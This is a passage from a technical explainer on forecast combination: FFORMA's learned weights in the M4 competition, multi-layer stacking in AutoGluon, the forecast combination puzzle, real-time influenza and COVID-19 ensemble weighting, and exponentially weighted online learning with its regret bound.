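Each series has only one holdout window, but the windows of all 100,000 series together contain up to 1.28 million outcomes. The best method in these windows varies from series to series. In the small demonstration in Montero-Manso's *Forecasting Metalearning Example* (2018), Theta had the lowest error on a quarterly series, exponential smoothing on a yearly one and the seasonal naive forecast on a monthly one.

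### From features to weights

The model in step 5 consists of boosted trees, small decision trees added one after another so that each reduces the error left by those before it. For a series with features a, the trees produce a score yᵢ(a) for each method i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ).

The loss for the series is the weighted average of the methods' own errors,

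L = Σᵢ pᵢ · OWAᵢ,

and training minimises the sum of L over all series.

Suppose we combine only three methods, with OWAs of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 on the months that were cut off. If all scores start at zero, each weight is 1/3 and L = 1.1. The derivative of L with respect to a score is pᵢ(OWAᵢ − L), which gives −0.10, −0.03 and +0.13. Training therefore lowers the loss by raising the first score, raising the second slightly and lowering the third. If later trees bring the scores to 1, 0.5 and −1, the weights become 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and L falls to 0.92.

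L is the weighted average of the methods' individual errors, not the error of the combined forecast. Suppose the outcome in one month is 200 and the three methods forecast 190, 215 and 230. With the weights above, the combined forecast is 201.8, an error of 1.8, while the weighted average of the three absolute errors is 13.3. Most of the difference arises because errors in opposite directions cancel. The least-squares formula for w accounts for this cancellation, but L does not. FFORMA's loss would favour the more accurate method regardless of how the errors were related.

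L is linear in the weights, so for a group of series with identical features it is lowest when the method with the smallest average OWA gets all the weight. If training continued to its limit, it would produce a rule for *selecting* one method. The weights stay spread out because training stops well before that, after 94 rounds of trees. Montero-Manso also preferred settings that restrained the trees more, although another set of settings had scored slightly better in cross-validation.

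With this simplification, training needs only one number per method and series. The absolute error of a weighted average of forecasts is never larger than the weighted average of their absolute errors, so for the MASE half of the OWA, L can overstate the combination's error but not understate it. Montero-Manso also expected positive weights that sum to one to overfit less than an unrestricted linear combination.

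### Why the features must come from the shortened series

Computing the features in step 2 from all 69 available months would be look-ahead, because the forecasts being scored start from month 51.

Suppose two series are identical up to month 51, after which one climbs steadily until month 69 and the other stays flat. Extending the past trend works best on the first, and repeating the last value works best on the second. Features from months 1–51 are the same for both series, so the trees must give both the same weights, which reflect how often such series keep climbing. Features from months 1–69 include the climb. The trees could then learn to give the trend method nearly all the weight whenever the measured trend is strong, because a strong trend in the training data is partly a result of the trend continuing through months 52–69.

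No such information exists when the forecast starts from month 69, so the recomputed features describe only the past. The trees would still apply the rule and give the trend method too much weight. Montero-Manso tuned the trees by ten-fold cross-validation over series, which wouldn't reveal the problem because every fold would contain the same leak. It would show up only when the forecasts were compared with the hidden M4 values.

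The training code in Montero-Manso's *Reproducibility* (2018) avoids this by cutting the series before any other step. Recomputing the features from months 1–69 for the final forecast is legitimate because the forecast origin has moved to month 69. But it brings back the mismatch caused by refitting, since the final fit for this series uses 35% more months than the first.

FFORMA's prediction intervals need another set of held-out forecasts. FFORMA sets the interval weights by comparing past outcomes with intervals centred on the combined forecast. According to the methodology page, the combined forecast used in this comparison must come from trees trained on other series, but the published training code applies the finished trees to the same series that trained them. Those forecasts will tend to be too close to the outcomes, so the intervals fitted around them will tend to be too narrow.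 The point forecasts are unaffected.

### The result and the gap to equal weights

FFORMA came second in M4, with an OWA of 0.838 in the organisers' results. The best-placed entry with equal weights, by Shaub, came seventh with 0.860, so FFORMA's score was 2.6% lower. Wang and colleagues note that a median of four simple methods, which also needs no estimated weights, came sixth. These entries used different base methods, so the weights alone do not explain the gap.

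Montero-Manso and colleagues report that FFORMA also beat a simple combination and the most popular individual methods. In the demonstration, learned weights had an OWA of 0.764 and equal weights 0.775 on the same nine methods. But we can conclude little from this comparison, because it used 15 series for training and ten for testing, and the best single method scored 0.634.

### What one origin per series can teach

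A single window is a poor guide to which method suits a series. Suppose method A's OWA is lower than method B's by 0.05 on average among series with similar features, but the difference varies from series to series with a standard deviation of 0.5. One series then gives almost no evidence about which method is better, but the average over 1,000 such series has a standard error of 0.5/√1000 ≈ 0.016, small enough to detect the difference. This assumes the series are independent, but many M4 series move together, so the real precision is lower.

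The trees therefore learn an average for series of a given type. A single window can't establish that B is consistently better on one particular series for a reason that none of the 42 features captures. One origin per series also can't separate a lasting advantage from one specific to the period just before the cut. If many series end at around the same date, a recession in their last H observations will favour whichever methods cope with recessions. Cutting each series at several origins would help with this, but it would require refitting nine methods to every series each time and leave even less history at the earlier origins.

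Another M4 entry, *GROEC* (Fiorucci and Louzada, 2020), did use several origins. It combined Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, with weights from a generalised rolling-origin evaluation on each series. It came fifth with an OWA of 0.843, only slightly behind FFORMA, and used three base methods instead of nine. Good weights evidently didn't require learning across series, at least for the many M4 series with longer histories.

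### Later tests

Combining methods has worked better than selecting one. *FRANS* (2022) reports a 10% advantage for FFORMA over choosing one method per series. *FFORMPP* (2019) found a similar difference with another system, which predicts each method's MASE from features. Using only the method with the lowest predicted error gave an average MASE of 1.75 on M4, while taking the median of the best four gave 1.57. On the monthly series, selecting a single method this way did worse than always using ARIMA (1.05 against 0.93).

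The hand-made features have proved easier to improve on. *FRANS* replaces them with 16 features extracted by a neural network, partly because some of the originals cannot be computed on short series. Ankile and Krange (2022), in *The DONUT Approach to Ensemble Combination Forecasting*, beat FFORMA significantly on M4 with automatic features and a more diverse set of base methods. Since they changed both, the improvement can't be credited to the features alone.

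Cawood and van Zyl added the M4 winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, to four statistical methods and compared several ways of combining them. FFORMA was the best on average. On the daily series, where all the base methods performed about equally well, only stacking improved on them. Their data split differed from the original one because they reused the forecasts submitted to M4 and evaluated by ten-fold cross-validation, learning the weights for each series from the test-period outcomes of others. This is a reasonable way to compare combination models, but nobody could have learned those weights during the competition, when the outcomes were hidden.

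*Breaking Silos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps FFORMA's structure but changes the loss. It combines neural forecasting models using 24 features and a single linear layer followed by a softmax. It trains this layer on validation data that the base models have not seen, minimising the error of the combined forecast, so the loss now accounts for errors that cancel between models. More complex networks did not improve the results. The combination beat the best individual model on up to 95.1% of test samples, depending on the task. Averaging alone often beats single models, though, so this figure doesn't show how much the learned weights added.

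*MetaARIMA* (2026) uses features to recommend settings for a single family of methods, ARIMA. Different ARIMA settings often produce highly correlated errors, so it draws up a varied shortlist before choosing one. FFORMA's loss does not encourage such variety, and its nine methods were diverse only because its designers chose diverse methods.

In the most recent comparison, *Foundation or Formula*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) rescored FFORMA's original 2018 forecasts on 1,000 monthly M4 series, alongside other leading entries and several pretrained forecasting models. The pretrained models are trained once on many series and applied to new ones without refitting.

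| Method | OWA on the 1,000 series |
|---|---|
| FFORMA | 0.831 |
| M4 winner | 0.848 |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 0.855 |
| Fiorucci and Louzada | 0.860 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 (pretrained) | 0.862 |
| Shaub's equal-weight entry | 0.864 |
| Equal weights: Theta, exponential smoothing, ARIMA | 0.868 |

FFORMA came first, ahead of models released seven or eight years later, some of which may have been trained on M4 data. Its OWA was about 4% lower than those of the equal-weight combinations. The table makes the ordering look more certain than it is. When Ebrahim and colleagues ranked 22 methods on each series, FFORMA had the best average rank, but its lead over nine others, including an equal-weight combination, was not statistically significant in a standard test. The leading entries' scores on this sample also differed from their published monthly scores by up to 0.03,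 as large as most of the gaps in the table.

The sample contains only series with at least 120 observations before the test period, and half have 281 or more. It therefore excludes short series, where weights estimated from one series at a time would be least reliable and learning across series should help most.

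## Multi-layer stacking in AutoGluon: separate data for each layer

FFORMA's trees learned how to weight the base methods from a single window per series. With several windows, a forecaster can fit more than one combination model and then use later data to combine those models. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (Bosch, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) tested this design with AutoGluon, an open-source library that trains and combines forecasting models automatically. No single combination model did best on every dataset in the paper's experiments. With multi-layer stacking, the forecaster doesn't have to choose one. The base methods form the first layer, several combination models form the second, and a final combination model in the third layer merges the second layer's outputs.

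### Which months each layer uses

For example, a monthly series might have T = 120 observations before the test segment, with a horizon and stride of H = 12 and K = 5 windows.

| Window | Base methods fitted on | Months forecast | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–60 | 61–72 | second layer |
| 2 | 1–72 | 73–84 | second layer |
| 3 | 1–84 | 85–96 | second layer |
| 4 | 1–96 | 97–108 | second layer |
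| 5 | 1–108 | 109–120 | third layer, then refitting the second |
| Test | 1–108 | 121–132 | test |

Bosch and colleagues call the procedure two-level time series cross-validation. It has five steps:

1. Fit the base methods afresh for each of the five windows and forecast the 12 months that follow.
2. Fit every second-layer model to the base forecasts and outcomes of windows 1–4.
3. Use these models to forecast window 5, and fit the third-layer model to their forecasts and the outcomes.
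4. Refit the second-layer models on all five windows, leaving the third-layer weights as they are.
5. Forecast months 121–132 with the base methods and pass the forecasts up through both layers.

Window 5 has to be kept out of step 2 for the same reason that base forecasts have to be held out. Otherwise, the third layer would favour the second-layer models that overfit most.

The base models from the last fold, trained on months 1–108, forecast the test months. They receive months 109–120 as inputs but are not retrained on them, so their training data ends a year before the test months begin. However, these same models' forecasts of window 5 determined the third-layer weights.

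The earlier windows still rely on base models trained on less data. This hardly matters for an hourly series of 17,544 values with H = 48, where the first fit uses 99% as much data as the last, but it matters more for short series. Bosch and colleagues dropped every series with fewer than 8H observations, which leaves at least 2H for the first fit and 6H for the last. The shortest monthly series they kept from M4 has 36 months for the first fit and 108 for the last.

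Step 4 creates another mismatch, because the forecaster fits the third-layer weights using models trained on four windows but applies them to models trained on five. Refitting was still worthwhile because it lowered the average error relative to the median forecast from 0.950 to 0.945, although training took only about two thirds as long without it.

### Greedy selection and the other combination models

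The experiment compared 33 combination methods, 31 with one layer and the other two with two layers. All used the same 11 base methods: three statistical methods, five neural networks, two boosted-tree methods and the pretrained model Chronos-Bolt.

Several automated forecasting systems use greedy ensemble selection by default. It starts with an empty combination and repeatedly adds whichever base method most reduces the error of the equally weighted average so far. It can add the same method many times, and a method's final weight is its share of the additions.

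The four held-out errors from the first section, (2, −2, 2, −2) for method 1 and (1, 1, −1, −1) for method 2, illustrate the procedure. The first step picks method 2, whose mean squared error is 1, compared with 4 for method 1. The second step picks method 2 again, because an equal mix of the two would have an error of 1.25. The third step adds method 1, which lowers the error to 0.89. The fourth and fifth steps add method 2 again, lowering the error to 0.81 and then 0.80. Method 1 was picked in one of the five steps, so its weight is 0.2, the same as in the least-squares solution. The weights are never negative and always sum to one, and the procedure works with any score, including quantile loss. Bosch and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 1,000 steps.

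The 18 linear models are weighted averages that differ mainly in how many weights they share. The one with the best quantile loss had a separate set of 11 weights for each of the nine quantile levels, or 99 weights per dataset, and used them for all series and all steps of the horizon. The most flexible version had separate weights for every series, step and quantile level. On the 32,436 monthly M4 series, with a horizon of 18, it had nearly 58 million weights, and each set of 11 had to be estimated from only five outcomes, one per window.

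The nonlinear models are boosted trees or a neural network that learn to predict the outcome from the base forecasts, with every step of every series as a row in a table. The remaining methods are the mean, the median, selection of the best base method, and three formulas that turn each base method's average loss directly into a weight.

Bosch and colleagues fixed a list of 14 second-layer models before running any experiments. It contained the median, one greedy ensemble, nine linear models and three nonlinear ones. The third layer was a greedy ensemble with 100 steps. A simpler alternative, stacker selection, used only the second-layer model with the lowest error on window 5.

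### Results on 50 datasets

The 50 datasets contain about 90,000 series from areas such as energy, transport, retail and health. The last H observations of each series were the test segment. The following table gives the error relative to the median forecast, averaged over the datasets by geometric mean, first for quantile loss at levels 0.1 to 0.9 and then for MASE. Elo ratings and wins are based on quantile loss. For each type of combination, Bosch and colleagues reported the version with the best average rank.

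| Method | Quantile loss | MASE | Elo | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 0.954 | 1306 | 20 |
| Linear | 0.947 | 0.975 | 1220 | 3 |
| Greedy selection | 0.952 | 0.975 | 1191 | 4 |
| Weights from average loss | 0.963 | 0.989 | 1130 | 3 |
| Stacker selection | 0.973 | 0.967 | 1157 | 1 |
| Median | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1000 | 3 |
| Best single base method | 1.001 | 1.026 | 1049 | 9 |
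| Nonlinear | 1.011 | 1.033 | 1046 | 4 |

On quantile loss, multi-layer stacking had only 0.2% lower error than the linear model, but its Elo rating was 86 points higher. Elo ratings, which come from chess, depend on how often one method beats another, not by how much. A lead of 86 points corresponds to winning about 62% of the time, and multi-layer stacking beat the linear model on 31 of 50 datasets, lost on 18 and tied on one.

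One dataset accounts for most of the discrepancy. On solar power output recorded every ten minutes, the error of multi-layer stacking was 2.16 times that of the median, compared with 1.16 times for the linear model. Without this dataset, multi-layer stacking would lead the linear model by about 1.4% on average.

The timing of the windows may explain the failure. The horizon there is 96 steps, or 16 hours, and each series is exactly 365 days long. If the series start at midnight, the test runs from 8 a.m. to midnight on the last day, and window 5 runs from 4 p.m. the day before to 8 a.m. The third layer would then have learned its weights mostly from nighttime data. Stacker selection also depended on window 5, and it presumably chose the nonlinear model, since the two had exactly the same error, 2.95 times that of the median.

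Bosch and colleagues found that multi-layer stacking usually ranked first or second on the 39 datasets where most of the combination models came within 20% of the best. It tended to do worse on the other 11, where the models differed widely. They suggest giving the third layer more data. In the solar example, a window covering whole days might help more than a longer stretch of the same night.

The single test window also limits what the win counts can show. If multi-layer stacking and the linear model were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 18 would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Even this calculation assumes the datasets are independent, although six come from one collection of building energy data and five from M4. However, Bosch and colleagues used the test results to choose the linear model from 18 versions, which favours the linear model. Multi-layer stacking also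 had a lower MASE, which supports its lead, but this was measured on the same test periods.

Every model was trained with only one random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the results would vary if the neural networks were trained again. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that when two combinations use the same base methods, this kind of variation in the base methods can obscure even large differences due to the weights.

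### Estimation error and the forecast combination puzzle

Bosch and colleagues present their results as evidence against the forecast combination puzzle, the repeated finding that estimated weights perform worse than equal weights. Whether they are right depends on what causes the puzzle. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes it to error in estimating the weights from a limited sample, and supports this with simulations and a re-examination of an earlier study of economic forecasts.

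Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, worked out the theory. The usual derivation of optimal weights treats them as fixed numbers, but estimated weights vary from sample to sample. If the weight w on method 1 is independent of the new forecasts f₁ and f₂, and both forecasts are unbiased, estimating it adds

var(w) · var(f₁ − f₂)

to the variance of the combined forecast. If the weights and forecasts do depend on each other, the combination can be biased even when neither forecast is.

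A short calculation shows when estimating a weight is worthwhile. Let w* be the best weight, σ² the mean squared error it achieves, and D the average squared difference between the two methods' errors. Any other fixed weight w has a mean squared error of

σ² + (w − w*)² D.

Equal weights therefore cost (½ − w*)² D. A least-squares weight from n independent held-out outcomes has a variance of about σ²/(nD), so estimating it costs about σ²/n. The two costs are equal when

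n = σ² / ((½ − w*)² D).

In the earlier example of two methods with uncorrelated errors and mean squared errors of 4 and 2, w* is 1/3, σ² is 1.33 and D is 6, so learned weights break even after eight outcomes. If the mean squared errors are 2.2 and 2 instead, w* is 0.476 and the break-even point is 440 outcomes, or almost 37 years of monthly data. With the 36 months of the weighting segment in the first section, estimating the weight would add about 12 times as much to the mean squared error as using equal weights would. Learned weights therefore need the most data when the base methods are about equally accurate, which is also when they can improve least on equal weights.

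The simulations by Claeskens and colleagues show both situations. They combined two forecasts of an autoregressive process, estimating the weights from 30 observations, and repeated this a million times for each setting. When the forecasts were about equally accurate, the combination had an error variance of 1.032 with equal weights and 1.067 with estimated optimal weights. This 3.5% increase is close to the 3.6% (1/28) that the approximation gives for the 28 available pairs of errors. When the forecasts differed greatly in accuracy, estimating the weights reduced the variance from 2.71 to 2.28.

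Ignoring the correlation between the errors worked well in both cases. Weights based only on each method's own error variance gave 1.034 in the first case and 2.32 in the second. They captured most of the gain with almost no downside, which agrees with Smith and Wallis's advice to neglect the covariances. Wallis (2011) adds in *Combining Forecasts* that competing forecasts often have similar variances in practice, which favours equal weights.

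Estimation error may not be the whole explanation. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on macroeconomic forecasting, reports that Elliott and Liao showed optimal weights can offer little gain even without estimation error, under realistic restrictions on how forecast errors are correlated.

### Whether the benchmark overturns the puzzle

The benchmark shows that learned combinations can beat a simple one, the median. Multi-layer stacking, whose design was fixed in advance, had a lower quantile loss than the median on 40 of the 50 datasets and a higher one on nine. The linear model beat the median on 38 and lost on 11, but it was chosen from 18 versions by their test results, so this comparison is somewhat too favourable to it.

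But the result is consistent with the estimation-error explanation, because the conditions were very different from those in the early studies. The best linear models share their weights across all the series in a dataset. On monthly M4 data, each set of 11 weights is estimated from about 2.9 million outcomes. These outcomes are far from independent, but even 1% of them would be enough to make the estimation error negligible. The base methods also range from repeating last season's value to large neural networks, so they differ more in accuracy than a group of similar economic models. Bosch and colleagues note that the early evidence came from small datasets, statistical models and point forecasts.

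Much of the gain didn't require optimising the weights. The formula that sets weights from average loss scored 0.963, achieving about 70% of the linear model's improvement over the median. It makes each weight proportional to exp(1/L), where L is a method's loss divided by the sum of all the methods' losses. Two methods with L = 0.08 and L = 0.10 get weights in a ratio of about 12 to 1, so the weaker methods have little influence. A plain median counts all 11 forecasts equally, so a median of the best three or four would have been a harder benchmark to beat.

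Equal weights can also be a safeguard within a learned combination. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) proposed a combination with several levels that includes the simple average as a candidate, and reported that this avoids much of the accuracy loss caused by estimation error. The multi-layer ensemble has a similar safeguard, since the median is among its 14 second-layer models. This helps only if the third layer relies on the median when it should, which it did not do on the solar data.

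Later evidence also depends on the setting. *Which Model, For Which Variable?* (2026) applies stacking to intensive care measurements and likewise finds that it beats simple aggregation, even with sparse data. The puzzle persists, however, in macroeconomic forecasts, where researchers first noticed it. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* reports that optimal weights performed poorly out of sample on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters until the forecasts were corrected for the dependence of errors over time.

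### How many windows are enough

Bosch and colleagues repeated the benchmark with one to five windows. Multi-layer stacking needs at least two, one for the second layer to learn from and one for the third. With two windows, it already did better than all the other methods, and the linear model came second. Nonlinear models, which have the most to learn, gained most from additional windows. Selecting a single base method worked best when it used only the latest window, which suggests that older windows were less representative of the test period.

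These numbers cannot be applied directly to a single series, where two 12-month windows contain only 24 outcomes. Even in large datasets, as with FFORMA, more series do not make up for an unrepresentative period. The Australian electricity demand dataset has five half-hourly series and a two-day horizon, so the five windows together cover ten days. On that dataset, multi-layer stacking was 23% less accurate than the median. Spacing the windows further apart would cover more varied conditions with the same amount of computation.

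That computing time comes mainly from the base methods. Their median training times add up to about 16 minutes per window, and each additional window requires fitting them again. Multi-layer stacking adds 12 minutes in total, compared with 11 seconds for the linear model. AutoGluon's *Version 1.5.0* release notes introduce multi-layer ensembles and automatic choices for the number of windows and how often to refit. They also report a win rate of up to 80% against the previous version, but the release added new models too, so the improvement can't be credited to stacking alone.

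### The pretrained base method

Splitting the series can't prevent leakage from the pretraining data of Chronos-Bolt, the strongest individual base method. If that data included months 61–120 of a series, Chronos-Bolt's forecasts of the five windows are not held out, and the combination models will give it too much weight. If the data also included months 121–132, the test error will be too low. Bosch and colleagues do not report whether Chronos-Bolt was pretrained on any of the 50 datasets. They took the datasets from the papers that introduced Chronos and Moirai, two families of pretrained models, so some overlap is plausible.

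The monthly M4 results are what overlap with the weighting windows alone might produce. Greedy selection and selecting a single method had the same error, 38% higher than the median's, which suggests that greedy selection put all its weight on one method that did well in the windows and badly in the test. Ordinary estimation error is an unlikely cause, given 2.9 million outcomes. But a change in the series could have had the same effect, and multi-layer stacking had the lowest error on this dataset even though it learned from the same windows.

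Bosch and colleagues got better evidence by removing the five most accurate base methods, including Chronos-Bolt, and repeating the benchmark with the other six. Multi-layer stacking scored 0.947 relative to the median of those six, almost the same as before, so its advantage doesn't depend on a pretrained model. The simpler combinations lost much of their advantage, with the linear model's score rising from 0.947 to 0.978 and greedy selection's from 0.952 to 0.990. Because the experiment also removed four other strong methods, we can't tell how much of that loss was due to removing Chronos-Bolt, or to any overlap in its training data.

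## Influenza and COVID-19 ensembles: weights tested in real time

Bosch and colleagues kept the last H observations of each series for testing, but those outcomes already existed when they designed the experiment. A real-time forecaster must fix the base methods, the weighting rule and the forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so it can't influence any of them. Epidemic forecasters have worked this way almost every winter since 2013, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started FluSight, an annual influenza forecasting challenge. They usually call a combination of forecasts an ensemble.

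### The FluSight Network: seven past seasons and one future season

CDC's own ensemble was a simple average of all the forecasts it received. In 2017, four research teams formed the FluSight Network to see whether an ensemble with learned weights could forecast more accurately. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes the attempt. The data were weekly percentages of doctor's visits for influenza-like illness, nationally and in ten regions. Each week, 21 base methods gave probabilities for seven targets: the percentage one, two, three and four weeks ahead, the weeks the season would begin and peak, and the height of the peak.

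| Step | Seasons used |
|---|---|
| Produce base forecasts | 2010/11 to 2016/17, each forecast made from earlier data |
| Compare weighting schemes | each of the seven seasons in turn, with weights from the other six |
| Estimate the final weights | all seven |
| Test in real time | 2017/18, with the weights fixed |

The combined probability of an outcome is the weighted average of the base methods' probabilities, with weights that sum to one. A forecast's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to a small range around each observed outcome, so higher is better. If a forecast gives that range a probability of 0.5 one week and 0.1 the next, it scores √(0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.22.

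The teams specified five weighting schemes before they compared any results. One was equal weights, and the other four differed in how many weights they had to estimate:

| Separate weights for | Weights | Free to vary | Score on left-out seasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each method | 21 | 20 | 0.400 |
| Each method and type of target (weekly or seasonal) | 42 | 40 | 0.406 |
| Each method and target | 147 | 140 | 0.404 |
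| Each method, target and region | 1,617 | 1,540 | 0.400 |

The teams had also committed to entering whichever scheme scored best, which was the one with 42 weights. It gave noticeable weight to only eight methods for the weekly targets and six for the seasonal ones. The most accurate single method received no weight because it was itself a combination of other methods in the set.

In 2017/18, this ensemble scored 0.337, or 17% less than its retrospective 0.406. Leakage or overfitting could cause such a drop, but so could the season, one of the most severe on record, with peaks in some regions over 20% higher than any seen before. Comparisons within the season are more informative. The ensemble beat all its base methods and came second of the 29 models in the challenge, behind an ensemble of human judgements. CDC's unweighted average of 28 models scored 0.321, about 5% less than the Network's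 ensemble, but over two thirds of those models were not in the Network's set. Reich and colleagues report that the learned weights also beat equal weights on the same 21 methods, which is better evidence for the weights themselves. However, all 77 combinations of target and region came from the same national epidemic in a single season.

CDC adopted the Network's ensemble as its main forecast for 2018/19.

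### When a later season may inform an earlier one

To score the 2013/14 season, the Network learned weights from the three seasons before it and the three after it, so no forecaster in 2013 could have had those weights. Reich and colleagues accepted this because they had so few seasons. If they had used only earlier seasons, they would have had no weights for the first season and weights learned from just one season for the second. Leaving out one season at a time always leaves six for training, close to the seven used to learn the final weights. This is a form of blocked cross-validation with a whole season as the block.

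The order of the seasons matters little if the methods' relative accuracy varies from winter to winter without a trend. If there is a trend, the retrospective score can be too good or too poor. Suppose method A is better in seasons 1–3 and method B in seasons 4–7, perhaps because B's team found a new source of data. When season 4 is left out, A is better in three of the remaining seasons and B in the other three, so the weights are about equal. A forecaster at the time would have known only seasons 1–3 and relied on A, so the retrospective score is too good. When season 3 is left out, A is better in two of the remaining seasons and B in four. The weights then lean towards B, which did worse in season 3, and the score is too poor.

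The base methods' training data also causes a less obvious leak. The methods that forecast 2014/15 had 2013/14 in their training data, so the weights for 2013/14 depend partly on errors from models already trained on that season.

Neither problem affects the final weights. All seven seasons came before 2017/18, so it was legitimate to use them all. The order could have distorted only the score of 0.406 and the choice between schemes, and the best three scores were within 0.006 of one another.

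### Figures as first published

Unlike the data in the earlier cases, epidemic data change after publication. Hospitals and clinics report late, and agencies correct errors, so each value needs both the week it describes and its publication date. A backtest that cuts today's corrected series at the forecast origin still contains look-ahead, even though every value describes an earlier week.

Suppose an agency first reports 100 deaths for a week and raises the figure to 150 a month later. Method A had forecast 105 and method B 145. A forecaster setting weights the following Monday would see errors of 5 and 45 and favour A. A backtest on the corrected series would find errors of 45 and 5 and favour B, using information that arrived a month later. The correction can also leak into the base forecasts, since a method will forecast differently when its latest observation is 150 instead of 100.

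At each origin, the base methods and the weights should use only the figures published by that day. The final test can use the settled figures, because these are the best estimate of what happened. The FluSight Network couldn't follow this rule completely because the versions published at the time were not available for some data, including the influenza figures from before 2014/15. Its teams could use later versions instead, so the retrospective scores for those seasons may be somewhat too high. The 2017/18 forecasts couldn't have had this advantage.

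Forecasters can also try to predict the revisions. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a system that first estimates what the latest figures will be after revision, then uses those estimates to forecast. The first step worked well overall, but reporting gaps over Christmas made some models' estimates too high in early January.

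### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub: new weights every week

Because COVID-19 had no past seasons to learn from, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which began combining teams' forecasts in April 2020, could learn weights only from the preceding weeks. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested whether such weights improved on an equally weighted median. They fitted every ensemble to the data as published at the time.

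Teams submitted quantiles for weekly cases and deaths in each state, one to four weeks ahead. The weighted interval score, or WIS, is twice the average quantile loss over the quantile levels. Dividing a method's score by that of a baseline that repeats the last value gives a relative score r, and the weight on method m is

wₘ = exp(−θ rₘ) / Σₖ exp(−θ rₖ).

Each week, the researchers recalculated r over a sliding window and chose the value of the single parameter θ that would have given the ensemble its best score in that window. All weights are equal when θ = 0, while at θ = 5, three methods with relative scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ensemble then takes the weighted median of the forecasts at each quantile level, so a method with more than half the weight largely determines the result.

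During development, from July 2020 to April 2021, Ray and colleagues tried windows of 4, 8 and 12 weeks and the full history, and found only slight evidence that 8 to 12 weeks worked best. They chose a 12-week window and the ten methods with the best recent performance, then kept these settings for forecasts from 3 May 2021 to 14 March 2022.

During development, the learned weights improved the forecasts of both cases and deaths. In the later test, they helped only with deaths, for which the weighted median beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week. For cases, the weighted median's average WIS was about 2,400 higher than the equally weighted median's. Nine months of rolling-origin results on real-time data had been misleading for cases, even without leakage, because the following months were different.

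Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by a few weeks. Some methods used this lag well throughout, so the ensemble could keep giving them high weight. Cases have no comparable early signal. One method had forecast cases well for months, but its team stopped submitting in June 2021. The weight moved to another method, the only one to predict the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave in July. That method kept predicting growth as the wave subsided, and within a few weeks it had the worst score of all. Much the same happened with a different method in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

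In January 2022, Ray and colleagues retrospectively tested a limit on the weight of any one method. Limits of 0.2 or 0.3 improved the case forecasts considerably, mostly near peaks, and the Hub adopted 0.3. This result is weaker evidence than the main test because they chose the limit after seeing the Delta failure it was meant to prevent.

The learned weights also did worse than the equally weighted median in Europe, for both cases and deaths. About half of the European teams covered only a few countries, so choosing the "ten best" often left only a few methods for a given country. Ray and colleagues suspect this caused the worse performance, but they did not test alternatives there, to avoid tuning on the test data.

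The equally weighted *mean* did badly because teams occasionally submitted wildly wrong forecasts, as several did for Ohio in February 2021 after a backlog of deaths appeared as a spike in a single week. Such forecasts have little effect on a median, and the Hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020.

### Why the weights arrive late

Turning points are difficult partly because forecasts can be scored only after their outcomes are known. At origin s, the forecaster can score one-week-ahead forecasts only up to origin s − 1 and four-week-ahead forecasts only up to s − 4. A window of the a origins before s therefore contains a − h + 1 scored forecasts at horizon h. A four-week window contains four scored forecasts at the one-week horizon but only one at the four-week horizon. A 12-week window contains 12 and 9.

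Ray and colleagues tried separate weights for each forecast horizon. This improved forecasts slightly at one and two weeks but made them slightly worse at three and four weeks, where there was less training data.

Suppose weekly cases go 100, 200, 400, 800 and then halve each week. Method A always predicts doubling, and method B always predicts no change. At the peak of 800, all of A's past forecasts have been perfect, so any rule based on past errors favors A. For four weeks after the peak, A predicts 12,800 cases and B predicts 800, but there are only 50. The forecaster can see after one week that A predicted 1,600 cases when there were 400, but has already published the forecasts for the next three weeks.

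Real methods are less extreme, but their errors look similar. Ray and colleagues identified 159 local peaks in state-level cases and examined the forecasts made one week before each. Learned weights gave better forecasts of the peak week but much larger errors for the weeks after it. A longer window wouldn't have solved this, because the best weights in one week did little to predict the best weights in the next.

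### Weighting by accumulated loss

Ray and colleagues left the more elaborate methods of online learning aside because these generally need more data. The basic one is nevertheless simple, and it comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the series being stationary. Start with equal weights on N methods. After each outcome, multiply each method's weight by exp(−η × its loss) and rescale the weights to sum to one. The weight on method k after t rounds is then proportional to

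exp(−η Lₖ),

where Lₖ is its total loss so far and η > 0 is the learning rate. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) traces the rule to work by Vovk in 1990 and by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994.

The regret is the combination's total loss minus that of the single method that turns out to be best over the whole period. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and are convex, so that a weighted average of forecasts never has a greater loss than the weighted average of their losses, the regret after T rounds is at most

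(ln N)/η + Tη/8.

To see why, let W be the sum of exp(−η Lₖ) over all methods. W starts at N and is always at least exp(−η L*), the best method's term, where L* is that method's total loss. So ln W falls by at most η L* + ln N in total. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, and convexity together show that ln W falls in every round by at least η times the combination's loss, minus η²/8. Summing over the T rounds gives η × (combination's total loss) − Tη²/8 ≤ η L* + ln N, and dividing by η gives the bound.

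The bound is smallest when its two terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T). It is then √((T/2) ln N), as *MetaCURL* (2024) and *Active Learning with Expert Advice* (2013) both state. For ten methods and 52 weeks, η is about 0.60 and the bound is √(26 × 2.303) ≈ 7.7 in total, or 0.15 a week.

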